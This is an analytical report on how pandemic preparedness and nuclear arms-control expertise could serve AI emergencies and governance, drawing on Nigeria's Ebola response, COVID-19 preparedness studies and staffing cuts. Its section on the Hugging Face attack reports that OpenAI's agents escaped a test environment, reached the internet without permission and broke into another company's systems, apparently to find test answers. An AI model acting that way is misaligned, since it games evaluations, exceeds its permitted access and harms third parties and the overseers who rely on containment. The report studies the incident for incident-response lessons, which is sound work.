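Lonergan argues that people should judge the September agreement as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. It doesn't limit either country's AI or change the balance between them, and it provides no way to verify or enforce compliance. The case for it is that both governments want to win the competition, but neither wants an accidental war caused by a machine error. Rivals have reached such agreements when they shared a similar fear. For example, after several dangerous encounters between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 on preventing incidents at sea.

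Lonergan also finds reasons for caution in the history of these measures. They are voluntary, so a government can easily drop them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Negotiators can also come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of what the talks were supposed to make safer. This could happen in a dialogue held twice a year to exchange views on risks and benefits.

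Still, Lonergan thinks that a well-defined channel is usually better than none, and that it can give early warning when a rival stops behaving as expected. Russia's withdrawal from information-sharing was itself informative. Washington would likewise learn something if Beijing stopped answering an AI channel it had used every week, but not from silence on a line that nobody had ever used.

The American nuclear centre already has duty officers, secure equipment and standard forms, and it took on cyber incidents without a new treaty. It could probably take on AI incidents too, with some training and a list of people to ring at the main developers. This would add little cost, because the centre already operates day and night for other reasons.

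But the American centre's direct link goes to Moscow. China has no equivalent centre connected to it, and no history of exchanging thousands of routine notifications with the United States. The American centre could therefore be adapted for AI incidents quite easily, but a Chinese counterpart and the habit of answering would still have to be built. The military working group may provide some of both if it finishes its memorandum.

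Washington and Beijing could also copy the hourly tests of the 1963 hotline. A daily exchange of harmless messages would show within a week whether anyone was there to answer, without revealing secrets or requiring the two governments to agree on what an incident is.

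## Does pandemic preparedness help a state handle AI emergencies?

A government warned of an AI incident still has to respond at home. Someone must find out what is happening, take charge, call in extra people and tell the public. Health ministries have spent decades building a standing ability to do this in epidemics, which is called preparedness.

Pandemic preparedness includes surveillance systems that detect unusual illness and laboratories that identify its cause. An incident command puts one person in charge and gives each task an owner and a deadline. Surge staff leave their usual jobs to trace contacts or run wards. Governments also stockpile vaccines, drugs and masks, and train officials to explain a danger to the public.

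Blood-testing laboratories and stockpiles of antiviral drugs are no help in a cyberattack, but incident command is less specialised. Firefighters in California developed the method after the wildfires of 1970, when neighbouring fire services had trouble working together, and health agencies adopted it much later.

### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

In October 2012 Nigeria set up a national emergency operations centre to run its campaign against polio. On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people, and was very ill when he landed. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. They had a diagnosis by 23 July, when the government opened a centre to manage the outbreak. He died two days later, after potentially exposing 72 people at the airport and the hospital.

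*Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Ebola centre relied heavily on the polio centre. The polio centre's deputy manager became manager of the Ebola centre, and several technical and office staff moved with him. They kept a list of every task agreed at a meeting, with the person responsible and a due date.

The polio programme also supplied field staff and methods, according to *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016). The WHO moved 25 polio workers from other parts of Nigeria to Lagos and Rivers, the two states with cases. Contact tracers recorded their visits on mobile phones, as the polio programme had done to track vaccination teams in the north. Polio workers had persuaded reluctant families to provide samples from paralysed patients, and this experience helped with people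 who resisted Ebola monitoring.

By 24 September, tracers had made about 18,500 visits to 894 contacts, or nearly 21 each. Ebola symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, so the tracers can have missed very few daily visits. Twenty people caught the disease, including the traveller, and eight died. Nobody fell ill after 31 August, and on 20 October the WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola. The same epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

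Polio work had not fully prepared Nigeria for Ebola. The polio programme had no hospital wards, and few health workers were willing to staff an isolation ward because nobody had trained them to treat Ebola safely. Money was slow to reach the centre, so Lagos State and outside organisations paid for the early work. Inaccurate press reports reached the public before official advice did, and some people drank a lot of salt water to protect themselves.

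Nigeria also had help and some luck. *Ebola in West Africa* recounts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent experts within 72 hours and helped call up 40 Nigerian doctors it had trained. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* partly credits the quick diagnosis of the first patient. In the three worst-hit countries, doctors took several weeks to recognise Ebola, and by then it had spread.

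The people who ran the response wrote much of the record. Shuaib was the manager who moved from the polio centre, and most of Vaz's co-authors worked for the WHO, whose polio staff they praise. Still, the polio centre probably made a large difference, because it gave Nigeria an experienced manager and a working team on the day of the diagnosis, which a government starting from nothing could hardly have had.

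Ebola was a fairly easy test of redeployment, though, because the old and new jobs both involved finding sick people and persuading families to cooperate. Contact tracing also suits Ebola unusually well, since patients don't spread it before they have symptoms.

The polio centre helped with other outbreaks until at least 2019, according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*. After Nigeria was declared free of wild polio in 2020, officials had to decide what the centre was for. Anyone who wants to keep such a centre for other emergencies will eventually face the same question.

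### Do preparedness scores predict fewer deaths?

COVID-19 allowed researchers to test preparedness in nearly every country at once. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group founded to reduce nuclear dangers, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on preparedness. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, but within three years more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19.

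Early studies suggested that countries with higher preparedness scores did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with countries' reported deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so higher-scoring countries had, if anything, slightly more deaths. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in deaths (the square of the correlation). A separate set of scores, from evaluations that outside experts carry out with each government, had a similar correlation of 0.37.

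In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was more closely related to infections. They estimated that the world would have had 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40% fewer if they had trusted one another as much as Danes do. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish, because high-trust countries differ from others in many ways.

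A health ministry can't transfer the public's trust in it to another agency. Officials might badly need that trust in an AI emergency, for example to convince people that a realistic broadcast of their president is fake. But an AI agency would have to rely on the public's existing trust in government, which arguments over COVID-19 restrictions may have damaged.

The comparisons used recorded deaths, and better-prepared countries tend to record a larger share of their deaths. If two countries each lose 1,000 people, but the one with good laboratories records 900 of the deaths and the other records 300, the better-prepared country appears to have done three times as badly. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus reached many of them early. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*,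 conclude that these distortions largely explain the scores' apparent failure.

When researchers corrected for both under-reporting and age, preparedness did seem to help. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that a 10% higher score on a preparedness index was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the 100 days after a country's first case. By 300 days the difference was about 10% and barely distinguishable from no effect. Some of the researchers have ties to the organisations that created the index, so independent replication would be useful.

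The measured benefit of preparedness also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with reported deaths in Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Ledesma and colleagues instead found the larger benefit in the first 100 days. The two studies counted deaths differently and covered different countries, so we can't tell from them when preparedness helps most.

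The evidence supports a modest benefit from preparedness on average, but a high preparedness score is a poor guide to how any one government will perform. In February 2020, for example, the CDC sent faulty test kits to American laboratories, and the country detected few of its cases for several crucial weeks. The United States had excellent laboratories, but no one could have predicted that mistake from a checklist.

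### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents running on them got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Public-health agencies had no evident part in the response, but the companies had to carry out many of the tasks those agencies handle in an outbreak.

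Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system used language models to sort through alerts and connected several suspicious signals. Its staff shut the intruder out, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. On 16 July the company announced the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

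OpenAI had much earlier warnings. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline but restarted cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

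A further alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. Its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI had made the connection 23 days after the June alarm and disclosed it one day later. A legal deadline for disclosure that started when a company understood what had happened would therefore have saved almost no time.

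In Nigeria, doctors diagnosed Ebola within three days of the patient's arrival. They knew roughly what the disease looked like and had a laboratory test for it. OpenAI's staff had no such test to show that odd behaviour in an experiment had become an attack on another company.

| Function | Ebola in Nigeria, 2014 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Hospital doctors suspected Ebola | Monitoring systems at both companies raised alarms |
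| Laboratory work | A Lagos laboratory tested blood | Investigators analysed activity logs and compared stolen credentials |
| Incident command | One manager led all the agencies | Each company ran its own response |
| Surge staff | Polio workers and CDC-trained doctors | Outside cybersecurity specialists |
| Supplies | Protective clothing, vehicles and phones | An AI model that Hugging Face could run itself |
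| Contact tracing | Tracers followed 894 people in person | OpenAI notified affected organisations |
| Isolation | Patients stayed in special wards | OpenAI shut down the main model involved |
| Public communication | The centre's manager spoke for the response | Both companies issued statements |

In the Hugging Face case, the counterpart to a medical stockpile was an AI model that the company could run itself. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before an emergency.

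Isolation took several days. OpenAI removed the agents' access and stopped the relevant tests on 20 July, but it didn't stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

Tracing the other victims has taken much longer. On 25 September, 67 days after it found the connection to Hugging Face, OpenAI said that a wider review had led it to notify dozens of organisations, including government bodies and universities (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, activity that went beyond what OpenAI had described. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other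 incidents only after outsiders reported them.

Public-health experience would probably have helped most with incident command. In Nigeria, each team reported every day to a manager who could order action. At OpenAI, one team saw a warning sign in May, but the response leaders still had not grasped its importance in July. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, but it could learn how from a fire service or a cybersecurity firm, so it would not depend on a health agency continuing to exist.

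### California's emergency office

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes, also receives confidential reports from AI developers, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The legislature gave this existing office its AI role by ordinary statute, which is much easier than amending the WHO's constitution.

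The office had no right to a report about the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained in July why the law might not apply. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

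Disease reporting starts much earlier. Nigeria sent an international notice about a single traveller, before anyone knew whether he had infected others. California could likewise require reports of unusual AI behaviour even when nobody has come to harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar rules, which officials could update as they learned which incidents mattered.

They also point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Published counts of AI incidents could therefore mislead people, as COVID-19 death counts did. A company with good monitoring would find more incidents and look more dangerous than a careless rival.

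Independent investigation is another practice worth copying. Shuaib and colleagues published a list of problems with Nigeria's response before the country was declared free of Ebola. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study how its agents behaved, but they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well the company had responded. Mission Local says the review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May. OpenAI's report describes several missed warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted, but an outside investigator would have been freer to ask who should have acted on them.

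### Pathogens designed with AI

Health capacity would help much more directly if someone used AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Doctors would need to recognise the illness, isolate patients and find treatments whether or not a model had helped design the pathogen. They could do this without an AI developer's cooperation, which matters if the attacker used a model with public weights.

Early detection could greatly reduce the work of contact tracing. If cases double every five days, an outbreak of 50 cases grows to 800 in twenty days. Nigeria had about 45 contacts for each Ebola case. At that rate, tracers would have to follow about 2,250 people if the outbreak were detected at 50 cases, and 36,000 if it were detected twenty days later.

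The evidence for this benefit is fairly good but indirect. Nigeria's experience and the corrected COVID-19 studies suggest that health capacity saves lives in natural outbreaks, but no known outbreak has involved a pathogen designed with AI. An attacker could release such a pathogen in several cities at once, choose one that spreads before people feel ill, or alter it so that standard tests miss it. Laboratories that can sequence an unknown virus and factories that can quickly make a new vaccine would then be more useful than stockpiles of drugs for known diseases.

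Pandemic preparedness limits the harm people can do by using AI to design pathogens, but it doesn't give anyone control over how companies develop AI. This protection is best seen as part of the ordinary value of preparedness, which increases if AI makes pathogens easier to design. Someone adding up the benefits of pandemic spending should count the lives saved once, not again as a spillover benefit to AI governance.

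### Other emergencies

Evidence that health agencies can help with other AI emergencies is much weaker. One of the closest cases is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Health Service used its existing emergency procedures to keep urgent care going. But it had never rehearsed a national cyberattack, and at first nobody was sure who should lead. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins slowed the attack by registering a web address that acted as its off switch. Hospitals still had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

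The health service could protect patients from some of the effects, while people who understood the software dealt with the cause. Something similar would probably happen if AI agents disabled a power grid. Emergency managers could move patients, deliver generators and tell the public what to do, but they couldn't find the agents or shut them down.

Nobody appears to have tested whether countries that are better prepared for epidemics also handle cyberattacks or AI incidents better. The question would be hard to answer because rich countries often have both good health agencies and good cybersecurity agencies, even if neither helped create the other.

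### The cuts since 2025

The United States has cut health capacity at home and abroad. In March 2025 it announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, which stopped operating independently that July. In April the CDC began laying off about 2,400 people, though it later brought some back. In August the health department said it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can design such vaccines within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence, so this cut directly affects protection against an unfamiliar pathogen.

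Other governments cut aid too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that global health aid fell by about a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion. The WHO was cutting staff at the same time.

Some governments have limited the damage. Congress largely rejected a proposal to halve the CDC's budget for 2026, and Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the country's health budget after the American aid freeze. Uganda contained an Ebola outbreak at 14 cases in early 2025, despite the disruption to American aid. Trained people and working habits can evidently keep a response going for a while after funding is cut, but one small outbreak so soon after the cuts is weak evidence of how long.

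The polio programme has lost funding as well. In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the international partnership behind the campaign, said its 2026 budget would be 40% smaller. Polio programmes employ the kind of field workers the WHO moved to Lagos and Rivers in 2014, so a country facing a new outbreak may now have fewer to call on.

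## How much nuclear arms control expertise is left?

Nigeria could send polio workers to fight Ebola because they were already employed. Similarly, nuclear specialists can help with AI only if someone is already employing them, and their field has been losing funding, treaties and government posts. Nobody licenses or registers arms controllers, so estimates of how many are left have to rely on foundation grants, government staffing and how much practice inspectors still get.

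### What foundations pay for

Outside government, people who study nuclear policy mostly work at universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Many of these organizations depend on a few foundations, whose grants the Peace and Security Funding Map records. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a 2022 prediction market question, lists the yearly totals below and names the Map as the source that will settle bets.

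| Year | Grants for nuclear issues ($ million) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | – |
| 2017 | 72.9 | +59% |
| 2018 | 83.7 | +15% |
| 2019 | 49.8 | −41% |
| 2020 | 33.5 | −33% |
| 2021 | 27.2 | −19% |

Grants fell by two-thirds from their peak in 2018 to 2021, and by 41% from 2016 to 2021. Bookkeeping may explain some of the swing, since a foundation can record all of a five-year grant in the year it awards it. Foundations also report some grants late, so the 2021 total may have risen since. Even so, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, which also relies on the Map, puts nuclear issues at less than 1% of peace and security funding in 2021.

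Most of this decline came before the field's best-known loss, the MacArthur Foundation's decision in 2021 to stop funding nuclear work. The foundation had funded such work for about forty years. It had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. In 2015 its board had set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. By 2021 the board no longer saw a "line of sight" to that goal, although it accepted that its grantees had achieved a good deal. This pessimism was reasonable, since governments still held more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

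The MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear security funding gradually. Twenty-eight organisations shared $21.3 million in closing grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Another 14 grants brought the total to just over $30 million, according to the foundation's *nuclear challenges capstone’s final grantees*. Part of the money was for bringing new people into the field, and part was for supporting its main organisations while they looked for other funders. The foundation made its last grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024.

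A small organisation could depend heavily on MacArthur. In 2021 the Arms Control Association had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million, a quarter of which came from MacArthur. The association was puzzled that MacArthur's board had left the field altogether when it could have chosen a more achievable goal. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called the decision "a big blow for the field". Both organisations had an obvious interest in more nuclear funding, but the complaint about the goal is fair, because failure to abolish a material within ten years is weak evidence of whether the same grants were training useful people.

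Toma (2022) forecast a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*. She had worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, the network behind the Map, and was writing to persuade new funders to enter the field. But she also thought some organisations should close or merge, because funders were giving them enough to survive but too little to do their work well. If she is right, and the specialists from closed organisations found other jobs in the field, a count of closures would overstate the loss of expertise.

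Toma put the usual level of funding at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder that also works on AI risks, had announced plans to give about $10 million a year. She therefore expected funding to settle at about $42 million a year after MacArthur's money ended and Longview's began. But grants in 2020 and 2021 averaged only $30 million a year, including about $10 million from MacArthur, which was already winding down. If Longview's money only replaced MacArthur's final grants, the total would stay near $30 million.

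Other money has come in since. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's other large traditional funder, led a consortium that put up about $10 million. If spread over three years, that would add $3.3 million a year, less than a quarter of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie also gave the Federation of American Scientists $2 million in 2024, more than eleven times its grant to the same group two years earlier. Smaller foundations can't fill the gap MacArthur left. Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 for the Arms Control Association, less than a fifth of what MacArthur had been paying it each year.

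Foundations pay for only a small part of the field's expertise, though. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, has been spending roughly $2.5 billion a year on nonproliferation. Much of this goes on securing and disposing of nuclear material, but some supports laboratory scientists who develop detectors and inspection methods. The fall in grants mostly affects people who propose treaties, criticise governments and train students, so it doesn't show how many people still have technical skills such as measuring plutonium.

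### From a separate agency to a merged bureau

President Kennedy and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, soon after a small group of outside experts had made the subject respectable. The agency had its own director, lawyers and scientists, and it represented arms control in meetings where the Pentagon and the State Department had other priorities. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish it. The Clinton administration eventually agreed, and the State Department absorbed the agency and its roughly 250 staff on 1 April 1999.

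The department has reorganised its arms control staff several times since. In 2005 it merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Former officials told a Senate subcommittee in 2008 that experienced specialists had left as a result, and some wanted Congress to bring back a separate agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the department had set no clear goals for the merger and so could not show whether it had worked. The Obama administration reorganised the bureaus again in 2010.

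In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the State Department's two bureaus responsible for arms control and nonproliferation as part of a much larger reorganisation. On 11 July the department dismissed more than 1,300 people, most of them civil servants. Democrats in Congress warned that the department was throwing away expertise it would need in a crisis.

The merger has defenders outside the administration, including at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and there is a decent case for it. One bureau had dealt mainly with limits on existing arsenals and the other with the spread of weapons to new countries. With hardly any treaties left to run, two sets of managers are harder to justify, and problems such as China's arsenal or Iran's uranium don't divide neatly between the two bureaus. Either arrangement can keep or lose its specialists, so the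 dismissals are more worrying than the merger, and it would be a mistake to count the merger as a second loss.

It is harder to say how many arms controllers the State Department lost. The diplomats' union estimates that the senior ranks of the diplomatic service shrank from about 1,200 to 725 between January 2025 and October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. The department rejects the union's report and says the changes made American diplomacy more effective. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a union survey of its members said the cuts and policy changes had made their work harder, but only 17% of those asked replied, and unhappy diplomats were probably more likely to answer.

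These figures cover diplomats working on every subject. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, but many of the department's arms control specialists are civil servants who can stay with one treaty for decades. The loss of nuclear knowledge could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall in senior diplomats suggests.

Newhouse (2026), in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*, reports on a bill that would let dismissed diplomats return without retaking the entrance test. The bill might bring back some good people, but the exemption would not help civil servants, who never had to take the test.

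In February 2025, the Energy Department dismissed staff at the NNSA, then tried to bring most of them back a few days later. Press reports put the number dismissed at about 300, while the department said it was fewer than 50. Managers had trouble reaching some of them because they had already lost access to their work email.

*The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, December 2026) argues that the United States has lost much more than an agency, including trained people, routines, professional relationships and "pre-negotiation capacity". Officials need that capacity to work out, before talks begin, what their government could accept, what it could check and what the other side is likely to demand. The seismologists who spent two decades preparing for a test-ban treaty were doing part of this work. An AI agreement would need similar preparation, and a government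 that has stopped doing it for missiles has fewer people who know how to organise it for data centres.

### What ended with New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons each (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). It also allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Between 2011 and early 2020 they carried out 328 in all, about 36 a year, so both used nearly their full allowance. They also exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year and notified each other of changes in between.

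Most verification under New START had stopped long before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The regular exchanges of data also ended that year. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, but Donald Trump said in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute.

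The expiry removed the binding limits and the legal basis for restarting inspections, but by then American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base for almost six years. Their other opportunities to practise in Russia had ended earlier or at about the same time.

| Agreement | What American teams practised in Russia | How the practice ended |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Inspecting missile bases and monitoring a factory | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001 |
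| CFE Treaty | Counting tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia stopped taking part in 2007 |
| START | Inspecting long-range missiles and bombers | The treaty expired in December 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Photographing military sites from the air | The United States left in November 2020 |
| New START | Inspecting missiles and counting warheads | Inspections stopped in March 2020 |

The gap in inspections between START and New START was much shorter. START expired in December 2009, and New START inspections began sixteen months later, in April 2011. Both negotiating teams included people who had carried out inspections under START, which helped them agree on procedures in about a year. By December 2026 the present gap had lasted six years and nine months, with no new treaty under negotiation.

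How much experience survives a gap that long depends on who the inspectors were. Suppose 100 people were qualified inspectors in March 2020. If they were civil servants and 8% left each year, about 57 would still be there in December 2026. But many American inspectors are serving soldiers, who change posts every few years. If a third moved on each year, only six or seven would remain.

Soldiers who have left inspection work still know how to inspect a missile, and a government that kept a list of them could call some back. Congress once made the On-Site Inspection Agency responsible for such a list. The agency's successor can also hold mock inspections, as the agency did before the CFE Treaty took effect. These would teach the procedures, but would be less useful for learning how to respond when a Russian base commander obstructs an inspection, for example by claiming that a door is jammed.

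Expertise has also declined much less outside the missile treaties. The IAEA still carries out thousands of field checks a year, although not at Iran's main sites, and the OPCW still inspects chemical plants. Their inspectors might be a better choice than missile inspectors for inspecting AI companies, since they are used to civilian industry. Fewer people know how to inspect a rival power's secret installations, which an agreement between the US and China might require.

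### Who could staff the talks promised in November?

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Its last point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official text published by Xinhua, gives no date or format for the dialogue and names no negotiators.

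Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a mechanism for communicating in a crisis, but the leaders announced no agreement on one. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* was more hopeful than most commentary because China had at least joined a discussion it had avoided for years. The article suggests checking whether negotiators are named at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

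Some of the likely subjects of negotiation would need very few people. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to give notice of missile launches. The United States and Russia already have one, as do China and Russia, so a small team could adapt the existing texts. China also voluntarily notified the United States before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. Beijing could open a counterpart to the American and Russian risk reduction centres so that it can receive such notices at any hour. American and Russian officers could train its staff, and the centre could later handle AI warnings too.

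Any new programme of visits between American and Chinese nuclear sites would depend mostly on people who have never dealt with their counterparts. Officials from the two countries have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and perhaps their test sites, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. One source said that the Chinese raised the idea first, though formal talks have not begun. In the 1990s, weapons scientists from the two countries worked together on ways to verify a test ban and protect nuclear material. That programme ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs. A scientist who was 40 when it stopped is now about 67, so few of the participants can still be working in a laboratory.

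A more ambitious option is a shared limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in New START. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thinks China would stay below this even if it loaded every launcher it has. Governments could declare such a limit without inspectors, but the European Council on Foreign Relations warns that it could become unstable without formal verification. Verifying it would mean rebuilding the American inspection teams and creating Chinese ones, since China has no history of admitting American inspectors to its missile bases.

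Most of the American officials who know the Chinese side best have left government. Mallory Stewart led the American delegation at arms control talks with China in November 2023. The talks achieved little, and China later suspended them over arms sales to Taiwan. Stewart has since joined the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. Paul Dean, who later oversaw arms control at the State Department as an acting assistant secretary, is now a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. According to Scripps News, he told CNN that visits to nuclear sites would be extremely valuable for building confidence.

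Former officials like these can stay in the field by working at think tanks, and American administrations routinely hire from think tanks. Foundations therefore in effect pay to keep some of the government's future negotiators up to date. This works only if think tanks have money when officials leave. The State Department dismissed its staff shortly after MacArthur's last projects were due to finish, so more specialists were probably looking for work just after one of the largest funders had stopped supporting it.

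China may be short of experts too. It has negotiated little with the United States on nuclear weapons, and its small community of arms control scientists grew up partly through meetings with American ones. It has more experience in multilateral bodies, including the negotiations that produced the test-ban treaty. But if Washington wanted to start serious talks in January, China's position might be a bigger obstacle than a lack of American staff. China says that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals, and experienced negotiators can't overcome that objection without a change of policy.

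### Where nuclear experts meet AI

Some arms controllers began working on AI without changing jobs. In February 2023 the State Department's arms control bureau launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Under it, governments should test military AI carefully, train the people who use it and keep humans accountable for what it does. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The bureau could use its existing diplomats and their experience of drafting texts that many governments can accept. But the declaration is voluntary and involves no inspections, so it required much less arms control expertise than a treaty would have. In 2025 the department merged the bureau, reorganising one of the few American offices with experience of AI diplomacy.

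The NNSA has helped test AI models. From April 2024 its specialists tried to get Anthropic's model Claude to reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. The company could not do this properly by itself, because correct answers about bomb design are classified. Its staff might not recognise a dangerous answer, and would not be allowed to see the documents needed to check it.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and national laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs without revealing secrets, and the company used them to generate several hundred artificial prompts. The classifier caught about 95% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, Anthropic found that news about the Middle East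 led the classifier to flag more harmless ones. These results are the company's own, but the method is a sensible use of scarce expertise, because a few specialists can write down warning signs that software then applies to millions of conversations.

Other laboratories have joined the testing. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum told the Energy Department to develop a way of testing AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological dangers. The next month, the US government's AI testing institute set up a task force to examine models for national security risks, with members from the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. The government therefore found a use for nuclear scientists in AI work within about two years of ChatGPT's release, by giving existing laboratories another task.

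Nuclear scientists are applying their expertise to AI by checking whether models can reveal too much about nuclear weapons, but this transfer of expertise is limited. A warhead designer can tell whether an answer about implosion is correct, but has no special advantage in judging whether a model is deceiving its developer or likely to break into another company's network. Verifying AI agreements would draw more on the weapons laboratories' other skills, such as making tamper-evident equipment and designing instruments that reveal one fact without revealing the rest.

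Some nuclear specialists have moved into AI policy, but the examples here don't show whether ten people have done so or several hundred. Sarah Case Lackner, a former IAEA officer, reported on the workshops between AI developers and nuclear security experts. Carl Robichaud ran nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation before he went to Longview, where colleagues fund work on AI. Other specialists stay at their organizations but receive money from new funders. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear weapons and other global risks.

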